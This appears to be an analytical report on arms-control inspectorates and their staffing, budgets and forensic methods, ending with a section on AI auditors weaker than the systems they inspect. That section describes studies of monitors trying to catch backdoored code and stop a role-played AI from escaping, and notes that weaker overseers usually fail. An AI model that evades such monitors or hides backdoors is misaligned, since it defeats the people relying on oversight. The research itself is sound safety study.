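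Two of his examples show the kinds of knowledge inspectors needed. Iraq claimed that only ten scientists had worked on its biological program, but UNSCOM noticed that there were no middle managers between the senior officials and the technicians, and deduced that Iraq was hiding people. It eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. At Al Hakam, the drier on the supposed pesticide line could make particles too fine to settle on crops but about right for reaching deep into the lungs. Anyone who had run a large laboratory might have noticed that the managers were missing, but only someone who knew what particle size a biological weapon needs would have suspected the drier.

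### What UNMOVIC changed

UNSCOM had to start inspecting within weeks of its creation, without an approved budget. Donations from governments and frozen Iraqi assets funded it in its early years. From 1996 it received 0.8 percent of the revenue from Iraq's permitted oil sales. UNMOVIC inherited this income and had more than two years to prepare before Iraq let it in. UNMOVIC's review compares the two bodies.

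| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | On loan from governments, which paid them | UN employees |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for all inspectors |
| Equipment | Mostly on loan from governments | Mostly its own |
| Sample analysis | External teams | Own screening laboratory and a network of outside ones |
| Recruitment | Mainly by expertise | More weight on geographic spread |
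| Fieldwork and analysis | Same people | Separate divisions |

The entry on training may be slightly unfair to UNSCOM. Tucker describes whole teams gathering in Bahrain for training before they flew to Baghdad, though UNMOVIC may have considered this too brief to count. Most UNSCOM inspectors still learned on the job. UNMOVIC owned its instruments, so it could train people in advance on the ones they would use, but it still had to borrow a few unusual items, such as ground-penetrating radar.

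The separate analysis division worked less well. UNSCOM's staff had been too busy preparing inspections to study all the information they received, so UNMOVIC gave the job to different people and planned to rotate staff between the two divisions. But during the inspections of 2002 and 2003, the divisions competed for the same few experienced people. UNMOVIC thought this competition might have eased as newer inspectors gained experience.

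UNMOVIC was again judging its own work, and its inspectors had less than four months in Iraq, too short a time to show that better training helps inspectors find more weapons. UNMOVIC acknowledges that the older arrangement also had advantages. In the early years many governments lent UNSCOM their best people, although they later tended to offer less experienced ones. Perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff then moved to UNMOVIC, so it did not have to build its expertise from scratch.

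### Expertise against independence

UNSCOM told its inspectors not to take instructions from any government, but Tucker thought that national interests influenced many of them, "if only unconsciously". The inspectors also depended on governments for information. UNSCOM's leaders could look at American satellite photographs but not keep them. The United States also lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. UNSCOM kept the film from those flights but had to tell the Americans beforehand which places it wanted to photograph.

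This dependence became a scandal in early 1999, when newspapers reported that the United States had spied on Iraq through UNSCOM. The reports describe at least two different operations.

From February 1996, a special UNSCOM team eavesdropped on Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq anticipated inspections and hid evidence, according to a press report reproduced by the Global Policy Forum. The United States supplied equipment. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to provide scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks, and that Britain helped decipher what the scanners picked up. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials admitted their government had received intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the search for weapons. The officials denied any joint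 effort with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

The other operation is harder to defend. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed for the inspectors, and used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that, on this account, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and the messages had nothing to do with its mandate. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* says the Post relied on documents and unnamed government employees. A White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed. The evidence for the antennas is therefore weaker than the evidence for the shared eavesdropping, which officials admitted,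 but the White House did not clearly deny the report.

Richard Butler, who then headed UNSCOM, insisted that his inspectors were not spies. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, privately thought there was convincing evidence that the inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government, according to press reports collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy. Arms Control Today wrote that the affair might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

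Iraq had been obstructing inspectors since 1991, so the spying can't explain why the obstruction began. But Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were collecting intelligence for its enemies, and the complaint turned out to be partly true. That probably made it harder for governments already sceptical of UNSCOM to support its return.

UNMOVIC responded by hiring its own staff from many countries. Its review says that this mix made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. But states can also demand independence as a way to get weaker inspectors. According to a report by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, some Security Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control professionals out of UNMOVIC, and Hans Blix resisted this while he was setting it up. Turning experts away because of where they used to work may make an inspectorate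 look more independent, but it also helps the inspected state. Putting them on the UN payroll makes the inspectorate more independent and keeps their skills.

### The OPCW's seven-year limit

The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation". If it hired inspectors at a steady rate and all of them stayed for the full seven years allowed, the average inspector would have three and a half years' experience, and the OPCW would have to replace a seventh of them every year. If they stayed for 20 years, the average would be ten years.

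Many inspectors leave at the same time. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) records that 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular tenure in 2023, and 21 of them were team leaders. The timing was bad because the pandemic had given junior inspectors fewer chances to gain field experience. Some skills are also hard to acquire at the OPCW. The OPCW (2025) says it has assigned staff to plan training and exercises for challenge inspections and other emergencies. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody there has carried out a real one, and those who have practised in exercises will normally leave within seven years.

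The limit does help open posts to people from more countries, because staff leave regularly. When member states discussed changing it in 2023, the vast majority supported modest amendments, according to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). But some would not agree to a general policy of rehiring former staff, because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. They also noted that the OPCW could already rehire inspectors.

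The OPCW has been able to rehire inspectors since at least 2014. The member states call this an "exceptional and interim measure", but they have renewed it four times. Rehired inspectors can stay for up to three years and fill at most a fifth of inspector posts, and the OPCW may use them only if no other qualified candidate is available. In OPCW (2023), the member states conceded that the tenure policy might limit how well the organisation does its job. They let the director-general extend up to ten staff contracts by a year at a time, for three years at most.

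The Executive Council went further in March 2025. Under OPCW (2025), former staff can compete for posts and serve another seven years, normally after at least three years away, but they may hold no more than 20 posts at a time. The council will review this in 2027. The member states set a 2026 deadline for their review of the separate rule for inspectors. All these exceptions bring back some experienced people, but they do not let the OPCW keep an ordinary inspector throughout a case as long as Syria's.

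### IAEA budgets without real growth

The IAEA's main staffing problem has been the budget freeze since the mid-1980s. Its largest contributors have generally insisted on "zero real growth", which lets the regular budget rise only with prices. If the agency's duties increase by 3 percent a year and its real budget stays flat, the money for each task falls by about a quarter in ten years, unless the agency becomes more efficient. Kessler (1989), in *Zero-Real Growth Budgets and External Support*, wrote that efficiencies and cuts to less important programs had at first left room for safeguards to grow, but that this room had run out.

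The budget has occasionally risen faster than inflation, but approved increases did not always bring in more money. In 1992 member states approved a modest rise for safeguards, but the agency did not benefit because the Soviet Union's contribution for that year never arrived. The Office of Technology Assessment also found that the United States, the largest contributor, consistently paid late because its budget year did not match the agency's. Developing countries insist on a balance between safeguards and technical assistance, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1998 report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Extra money for inspectors therefore tends to require extra money for assistance.

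The policy is still in force. The IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* says that it "adheres to zero real growth". APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* describes pressure from some governments for zero nominal growth, under which the budget doesn't keep up with prices.

Governments make up part of the shortfall with voluntary contributions. These can fund better equipment but not more permanent inspectors, because the IAEA does not use them to pay safeguards inspectors' salaries. The number of inspectors therefore depends on the regular budget, as Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Antiproliferation GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA* explains. Voluntary money also makes the agency more dependent on a few donors. In 2004 the United States provided more than 34 percent of the safeguards budget through its dues and voluntary cash contributions,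 according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005). The same report warned of a "looming human capital crisis" because many inspectors and safeguards managers were due to retire within five years.

Tight budgets mattered less before 1991, when extra money would probably have paid mostly for more checks of declared material. They contributed more to the lag once governments also expected the agency to look for undeclared sites.

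The OPCW's money troubles are more sudden. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the organization was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. Sabrina Dallafior, the director-general, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The shortage may interrupt the destruction of munitions in Syria just when the government there is finally letting inspectors work.

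### What rosters and outside specialists can do

An inspectorate can hire some experts only when it needs them. UNMOVIC kept a small headquarters staff and trained a roster of specialists from more than 50 countries, whom it could call up at short notice on short UN contracts. This let it choose specialists in the technologies Iraq had declared. The IAEA had brought in outside centrifuge specialists in 1991, when it had none of its own.

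A roster works well for skills that are common in industry. It helps less with weapons production, because the same few countries still have nearly all the experts. An inspectorate also cannot count on getting everyone it needs at the same time. If a mission needs five specialists and each has an 80 percent chance of being free, all five will be available only about a third of the time. Listing several people for each skill solves this problem for vaccine engineers, but there may be too few people with experience filling warheads with anthrax to do the same.

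Visiting specialists also arrive without knowing what earlier teams saw or heard from officials. Under UNSCOM, new inspectors spent much of their time catching up on sites, issues and people. UNMOVIC concluded that UNSCOM had needed a larger permanent core of staff who knew the history of Iraq's programs. A roster can add to such a core but can't replace it, and the OPCW's tenure limit and the IAEA's budgets make a permanent core difficult to maintain.

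### Teaching people to recognise banned weapons

Training more inspectors creates another risk, because the knowledge needed to find a weapons program can also help someone build one. UNMOVIC's courses covered the technologies of banned weapons, and its trainees came from many countries that had never had such weapons. UNMOVIC could have relied on the few countries that already had the knowledge, but then it would have depended on much the same governments as UNSCOM did.

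Staff turnover makes the problem slightly worse, because inspectors who leave take what they have learned with them and their replacements have to be trained. An inspectorate with 100 posts and a seven-year limit on service has to train about 14 new people a year, compared with 5 if everyone stayed for 20 years.

The risk from a course of several weeks is probably small. Recognising a production line takes much less knowledge than running one, and a government that wants weapons can draw on its own scientists and the open literature. Specific details, such as how to keep an agent stable or which particle size works best, are more dangerous to teach, but they can also expose a cover story, as the drier at Al Hakam did. Governments faced a similar choice over how much to disclose about the Novichoks.

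An inspectorate can limit the risk by teaching all its inspectors to spot suspicious equipment and leaving the most sensitive details to a few from countries that already know them. The other inspectors then have to trust those few to interpret the evidence, and after UNSCOM some governments would be reluctant to accept that.

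## How nuclear inspectors narrowed the gap after 1991

IAEA inspectors were short of money and had no new legal powers when they arrived in North Korea in May 1992, but their laboratories were ahead of the state they were inspecting. By July they had evidence, some of the best of it from dust, that North Korea's account of its plutonium was false.

### What the dust in North Korea's glove boxes showed

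North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but put off safeguards until April 1992. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, recounts that North Korean officials then admitted separating about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. They said they had done this in a single operation in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon.

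The inspectors sampled the plutonium, several kinds of waste, and dust from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. The most radioactive waste was hard to reach, and North Korean officials said some workers received excessive radiation doses while retrieving it. The IAEA sent the samples to its own laboratory in Austria and to others in Europe and the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the United States almost certainly could not have visited these buildings itself.

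The laboratories could date the plutonium from the americium-241 in it. Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, and one of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years (Wellum, Verbruggen and Kessel, 2009). Chemists who separate plutonium from spent fuel also remove the americium, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none. After that, americium builds up at a known rate.

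If a batch starts with N₀ atoms of plutonium-241, N₀ × e^(−λt) of them remain after t years, and the rest have become americium. Dividing the americium by the remaining plutonium-241 gives:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = e^(λt) − 1, with λ = ln 2 ÷ 14.3 ≈ 0.0485 per year

The formula ignores the decay of the americium, which hardly matters here because its half-life is more than 400 years. The unknown starting amount N₀ cancels out, so a laboratory can date a speck of dust without knowing how much plutonium the plant made.

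| Years since separation | Ratio | Date of separation, for a sample from mid-1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1991 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1990 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1989 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1987 |

The measurement doesn't have to be very precise. For two-year-old plutonium, a 10 percent error in the ratio shifts the date by only about ten weeks.

The IAEA's analyses of the dust pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea's account had been true, all the dust would have been about two years old. A careless separation can leave some americium behind and make plutonium look older than it is, which might explain the 1989 date. Plutonium that looks too young is much harder to explain. The 1991 date means that someone was purifying plutonium that year, even if it came from an earlier batch.

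Three ages don't prove that there were three operations, because dust from different years can mix. If half the plutonium-241 in a sample dates from 1989 and half from 1991, the ratio comes out at about 0.10 and the sample appears to date from 1990. But a mixture requires at least two batches, so mixing could not reconcile the samples with North Korea's claim that there had been only one.

The IAEA made two other checks that didn't depend on dates. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should have the same share. The share in the waste and glove boxes differed from that in the plutonium North Korea had handed over, which suggested that the plant had processed other rods too. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been in the reactor longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed.

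North Korea replied that its recent waste had mixed with waste from a small experiment in 1975, and that the IAEA had misjudged how evenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the measurements in the glove boxes. Plutonium from 1975 would have had a ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of nearly 1.3 by 1992, so it could not have made the dust look only a year old.

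### Grams or kilograms

The laboratories could show that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. In its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the IAEA told the United Nations that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". An old research reactor would account for a few tens of grams at most, but the newer reactor at Yongbyon could have produced several kilograms. Albright gives an estimate of 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warns that such figures may be too high because no analyst wanted to underestimate the danger.

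The waste could have helped to settle the question, because its amount and composition depend on how much fuel a plant has processed. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two hidden waste sites. At one, North Korea had covered concrete tanks with earth and landscaped them. At the other, someone had piled earth around the ground floor of a two-storey building so that it looked one storey high, and older pictures showed trenches running to it from the plutonium plant. According to an American official, North Korea had camouflaged both sites shortly before the inspections began. It apparently had not realised that dust in the glove boxes could give it away as well.

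Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992, when North Korea was still inviting them to see anything they liked. They saw one storey under military control and had no equipment for finding a basement. When they later asked to look under the floor and take samples, North Korea refused. It said the sites were military and objected to the IAEA using information from a third party.

On February 9, 1993, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the treaty. The Board of Governors reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, but the Council declined to take enforcement action. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, just before it was due to take effect.

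A year later the inspectors lost another source of evidence. North Korea began to unload the reactor in May 1994, and the IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core. The measurements would have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or was a later replacement. North Korea offered to let inspectors pick rods from the storage pond afterwards, when nobody could tell which position each had come from. It then emptied the reactor much faster than expected, using a machine that Western intelligence hadn't known about. By June 2 the IAEA said it could no longer select the rods.

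### Reading single particles

The swipes in North Korea were an early use of environmental sampling, which became the IAEA's most important new technique of the 1990s. According to the IAEA, the technique began in Iraq, where inspectors wiped damaged objects with cotton towels because bombing had made ordinary sampling impossible at one site.

In 2002 the IAEA described how its laboratory screens a swipe. Staff first measure the swipe's gamma rays while it is still in its bag, which reduces the risk of contaminating it. They then use X-rays to look for uranium, and can detect less than a millionth of a gram. The results help them decide how to handle the swipe safely and which detailed analysis to use.

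The two main kinds of detailed analysis are bulk analysis, which measures the average mixture of isotopes across the whole swipe, and particle analysis, which examines individual specks. The IAEA considers bulk analysis more sensitive, but a particle can indicate how far the uranium was enriched, whether the material has been in a reactor, what process it went through and how old it is.

The average enrichment of a swipe sample can hide its most important particle. Suppose a swipe picks up 1,000 nanograms of natural uranium, which contains 0.71 percent uranium-235, and 1 nanogram of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The average is 0.77 percent, barely different from natural uranium. An analyst who finds the enriched particle and measures it separately will get 60 percent.

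Particles are also very hard to clean away. A gram of uranium oxide ground into specks a thousandth of a millimetre across yields about 170 billion particles. If a cleaning crew removes all but one in a million, about 170,000 remain. Each weighs around six trillionths of a gram, and the IAEA's instruments can detect less than one trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. Iraq's staff had scrubbed Al Hakam well enough that inspectors' samples came back clean, but the disinfectant and heat that can destroy bacteria and toxins can't destroy uranium.

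Laboratories have since also learned to date particles individually. Researchers at JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, dated single plutonium particles of about a trillionth of a gram. The particles were 3.92 years old, and the measured ages were off by 41 days on average. With that precision, laboratories can date particles from 1989 and 1991 separately instead of averaging them into a false date of 1990, provided that the particles haven't stuck together.

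Particles don't show how much material a plant made, and they don't always show who made it, because second-hand equipment can carry dust from its previous owner. Inspectors also have to get into the building, or at least near it, to take wipe samples.

### The reforms, from intelligence to the whole state

The IAEA changed its safeguards over roughly a decade, as Hibbs (2015) describes in *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards*. It could make some of the changes on its own authority, but others required the consent of each inspected state.

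The International Atomic Energy Agency began to accept intelligence from member states, which it had avoided before the Gulf War. In North Korea, inspectors learned from it which building had a basement. But the agency also has to judge what it receives, because a government can share only what suits it or share something false, as with the forged documents purporting to show Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger.

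The agency also asked for design information earlier. Under the old rule, a state normally had to describe a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally spend years building one without telling the inspectors. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Building a plant in secret became a violation, and inspectors no longer had to show that it held any uranium.

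The IAEA next turned to environmental sampling. Existing agreements already allowed it wherever inspectors had access, but they mostly had access only to declared facilities. In 1993 the IAEA started a program to work out which further measures it needed, including ones beyond its legal authority. After planning and negotiation, the program produced the Additional Protocol in 1997.

The protocol covers much of what Iraq had exploited. A state reports on its whole nuclear industry, including the earliest stages of uranium processing and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared facilities, which the agency calls complementary access, and take environmental samples there. Special inspections already offered some of this in theory, but Kelley counts only two minor uses of them in about 50 years, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Kelley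 thinks the agency has in practice given them up.

Finally, the IAEA started to evaluate each state as a whole, instead of setting inspections mainly by the amount of declared material. Between 2002 and 2004 its planners adopted the term "state-level" safeguards for this approach, in which the agency uses everything known about a country to work out how it might get a bomb. This makes better use of a small staff. It also involves more judgement, and several governments, especially Russia, later objected that it might impose arbitrary obligations on states the agency distrusted. They had a point, since rules that treat every country alike are harder to abuse, but inspectors following such rules had missed Iraq's weapons program.

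### What the reforms found in Iran

In February 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran was building a large centrifuge plant at Natanz. Soon afterwards it concluded that Iran had deceived it for twenty years about enrichment, plutonium separation and other work. The agency had never cited Iran for a violation in the 29 years since the country's safeguards agreement came into force. More than half of the hidden work took place after 1991, when inspectors had already learned from Iraq what a state could conceal.

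Inspectors had some leads in the 1990s. Several governments gave the IAEA information about possible undeclared work, and Iran agreed to informal "transparency visits" at a few sites, but inspectors could confirm nothing there. A former head of safeguards later claimed that in early 2002, just before intelligence agencies briefed the IAEA on the enrichment plant at Natanz, IAEA staff suspected that Iran had been breaking its agreement for about five years. That may be true, but people tend to remember their suspicions better once events have proved them right. The decisive tip about Natanz came from the agencies' briefings.

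This is only a partly fair test of the reforms, because Iran had not accepted the Additional Protocol and so the agency lacked its strongest new tool. Still, the intelligence agencies found the plant, and the inspectors contributed by establishing what Iran had been doing.

Inspectors investigated Iran's enrichment program much better than they could have in the 1980s. Iran at first refused to let them take swipe samples at places they suspected of belonging to the program. When it gave in, the samples revealed traces of enriched uranium at a key workshop. In August 2003 the inspectors found that Iran had altered the building, which may have distorted the results. Even so, the remaining traces gave them physical evidence to compare with Iran's account.

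Iran agreed to apply the protocol voluntarily from December 2003, mainly to avoid being reported to the Security Council. In early 2004 inspectors used their new access at several sites, some of them military, and found reprocessing equipment. Between June and September they visited six locations linked to centrifuges, lasers, plutonium separation and other undisclosed work. Yet Hibbs thinks the most startling discoveries came from Iran's own admissions that it had deceived the agency, for example about testing centrifuges with uranium gas. It is hard to say how much credit the inspectors deserve for these admissions, because Iran made them while inspectors were collecting evidence and governments were threatening to refer it to the UN. The same doubt applies to Iraq's 1995 admission about Al Hakam.

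Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, after its deal with European governments collapsed. It later resumed, then stopped again in February 2021.

A new IAEA investigation, begun in 2019, concerned four places where Iran had never declared nuclear material or activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency's May 2025 assessment contained clear evidence of violations but none of a current illicit program. The IAEA had therefore exposed old work that Iran had kept secret for years. It is much less certain that the agency would have noticed a new secret plant quickly, since by then it had been without the protocol for four years.

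### South Africa, which wanted inspectors to believe it

South Africa built nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them by 1991 and revealed the program in 1993. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, counts seven devices, while the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the government had admitted to assembling six. Kelley's count probably includes one that was never finished.

Working out how much bomb material South Africa had made and where it had gone was complicated, but the IAEA's accountants were trained for it. Verifying the weapons was harder because South Africa had already taken them apart and destroyed most of the records, and the agency's own staff didn't know how to verify the design and destruction of a bomb. South Africa let outside weapons experts join the inspectors, and a few people settled the matter through visits and analysis.

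Iraq had also destroyed weapons and left inspectors without proper records, but South Africa invited inspectors to every site connected with its program. South Africa's highly enriched uranium, the most important evidence, still existed, so inspectors could measure it.

Trust also mattered, and Kelley stresses that the IAEA doesn't get to choose whom governments trust. South Africa was allowed to keep its highly enriched uranium under ordinary safeguards, while the United States removed even a storage cylinder of a uranium compound from Libya. The South African case shows how well inspectors can work with a willing government, but it is poor evidence that they could have found the program without its help. Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is not to destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it.

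### Better evidence, no better enforcement

None of the reforms gave the IAEA power to enter a building against a government's will or to punish a refusal. Once the agency has evidence of a violation, it still depends on its Board and the Security Council to act, and that process has become slower.

| Case | First evidence or start of investigation | Finding of non-compliance | Report to the Security Council | Total time |
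|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | July 1992 | April 1993 | April 1993 | 9 months |
| Iran, enrichment and other work | February 2003 | September 2005 | February 2006 | 3 years |
| Iran, undeclared locations | 2019 | June 2025 | September 2026 | About 7 years |

Three cases are too few to prove a trend, and the Board had reasons for waiting. In 2003 European governments were offering to hold back a finding in return for Iran's cooperation, which produced much of what inspectors learned. But Hibbs notes that Iran later argued the three-year delay had weakened the Board's case for reporting it to the Security Council. He also thinks the great powers had largely agreed about North Korea and Iraq but were divided over Iran, which exploited the divisions to gain time.

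Even a quick referral achieved little in North Korea's case. In June 1994 the United States struggled to draft sanctions that China and Japan would accept. The Board itself suspended about $250,000 a year in technical aid as a penalty, and North Korea left the IAEA in response. North Korea then agreed in talks with the United States to freeze its program, but still did not let inspectors find out how much plutonium it had made earlier.

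The Security Council passed a series of resolutions against Iran from 2006 to 2010, which the 2015 nuclear deal later replaced. The old resolutions came back into force on September 28, 2025, thirty days after Britain, France and Germany asked for their return, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Governments can therefore penalize a violation when they want to, but more than a year later the renewed sanctions had not got inspectors back into the places they most wanted to see.

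Military strikes have made inspection harder. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, the day after the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the United States joined in on June 22. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes the finding as the apparent start of the escalation that led to the strikes, after which Iran also turned against the agency. The timing doesn't show that the finding caused the attack, but it gives other states reason to fear what may follow if they let inspectors build a case against them.

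### What the IAEA can verify in Iran in late 2026

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement on November 20, the day the IAEA's Board passed another resolution against it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026.

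Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The table is based mainly on the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026).

| Subject | Last good information | What the IAEA can verify now |
|---|---|---|
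| Bushehr power plant | September 2026 | Material and design |
| Enriched uranium | June 2025 | Neither amount nor location |
| Centrifuge production | February 2021 | Nothing |
| Plans for new reactors | February 2021 | Only what Iran announces |
| Undeclared sites | February 2021 | No access under the protocol |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | None | Neither location nor contents |

The enriched uranium is the most urgent problem. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from information Iran had supplied and the plants' past operating records. At 60 percent, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg as a significant quantity, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check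 such material every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They have not done so for about seventeen months.

In *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the Arms Control Association judged it likely that Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent had survived the strikes of June 2025. According to the association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the IAEA when the strikes began that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and would explain them in due time. Some of the highly enriched uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Commercial satellite pictures from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance, but the pictures can't show what the vehicles were carrying.

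Even if inspectors returned tomorrow, they might not be able to account for all the highly enriched uranium. They would have to measure everything again, because they can no longer rely on seals and cameras to show that earlier measurements still hold. If they found 400 kg, the missing 41 kg would contain almost exactly one significant quantity of uranium-235, and they would have to decide whether bombs had scattered it, rubble had buried it or Iran had taken it. Particle analysis could confirm that highly enriched uranium had been in a tunnel, but not that 41 kg of it was still there.

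Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and asked the IAEA to keep its findings confidential. These worries are understandable, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is would also help anyone planning to bomb it. But they don't release Iran from its obligations. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and the June report shows that Iran was also keeping inspectors out of ten facilities that the 2025 strikes had not damaged.

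The IAEA has suggested that Iran start with gradual, technical steps. On November 15 an Iranian spokesman ruled out any real improvement in cooperation while current conditions last, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

The Isfahan enrichment plant is the only facility on Iran's list that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the plant's design on paper in Tehran if a visit was impossible. In November it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium.

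## Evidence on AI auditors that are weaker than the systems they test

The IAEA has never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan because it has no access. An AI inspector could have complete access to another AI system and still miss something important if the system was better at concealing it than the inspector was at finding it. Researchers have tried to measure this risk with games between stronger and weaker models. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators also published evidence from tests of the most capable models.

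### What an AI inspector would do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the checking of an AI agreement into two parts that closely match correctness and completeness. The verifier first checks whether each side trained its models as it declared, and whether those models get the results it reported on agreed tests. The verifier then looks for undeclared work, either in known data centres whose computing time isn't fully accounted for or in hidden ones.

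An AI inspector would mainly help with the first half. Suppose two governments agree to test every powerful model for dangerous knowledge of weapons before anyone deploys it widely. The developer loads the model into a sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved. The environment confirms that this is the same model the developer intends to deploy. The inspector then gives the model tasks, examines its answers and reports a verdict, which is the only thing that leaves the environment.

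The main attraction of AI auditors is confidentiality, because a human inspector who has read a rival's code can't forget it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think an AI system that both sides trust could check complicated properties of a model without revealing its secrets. They add that this depends on favourable developments in AI, and that today's chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. They expect many important properties to remain hard to verify even with perfect security, because the science of testing models is still young.

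### Why the inspector would probably be weaker

Neither side is likely to accept the other's secret model as an inspector, since its makers could have trained it to overlook things, and neither will want to hand over its own best model. An obvious compromise is a model with published weights (the numbers that define it), which both sides can examine. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading models of this kind performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers also have stronger models that they haven't released.

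Both governments would need time to examine the inspector and would then want to keep it unchanged, because any update could raise the original concern again. If approval took six months and the inspector were then used for a year, it would be roughly two years behind the best released models by the end of that year.

The capability gap can be much smaller inside companies. AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor may be as capable as the agents it watches, but a foreign government would have little reason to trust it. Evidence about these monitors is therefore only partly relevant to an inspector that rivals have to agree on.

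### Four games between stronger and weaker models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, directly measured the effect of the gap in ability by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They varied the ability of both sides, using 14 models that ranged from a small version of Llama 3.2 to ChatGPT-4o.

For each game, every model got one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers used the Elo system from chess:

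chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G is the overseer's rating and H is the opponent's. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, then used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

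| Game | The overseer's task | As models became more capable | Estimated success, 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer through discussion and votes | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer says whether a program has a hidden malicious function | Attackers improved much faster | 10.0% |
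| Wargames | A monitor stops a company's AI from escaping in a role-play | Monitors improved, escaping AIs barely changed | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is much higher than the others largely because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, and at this gap the judge's ability adds almost nothing to that rate.

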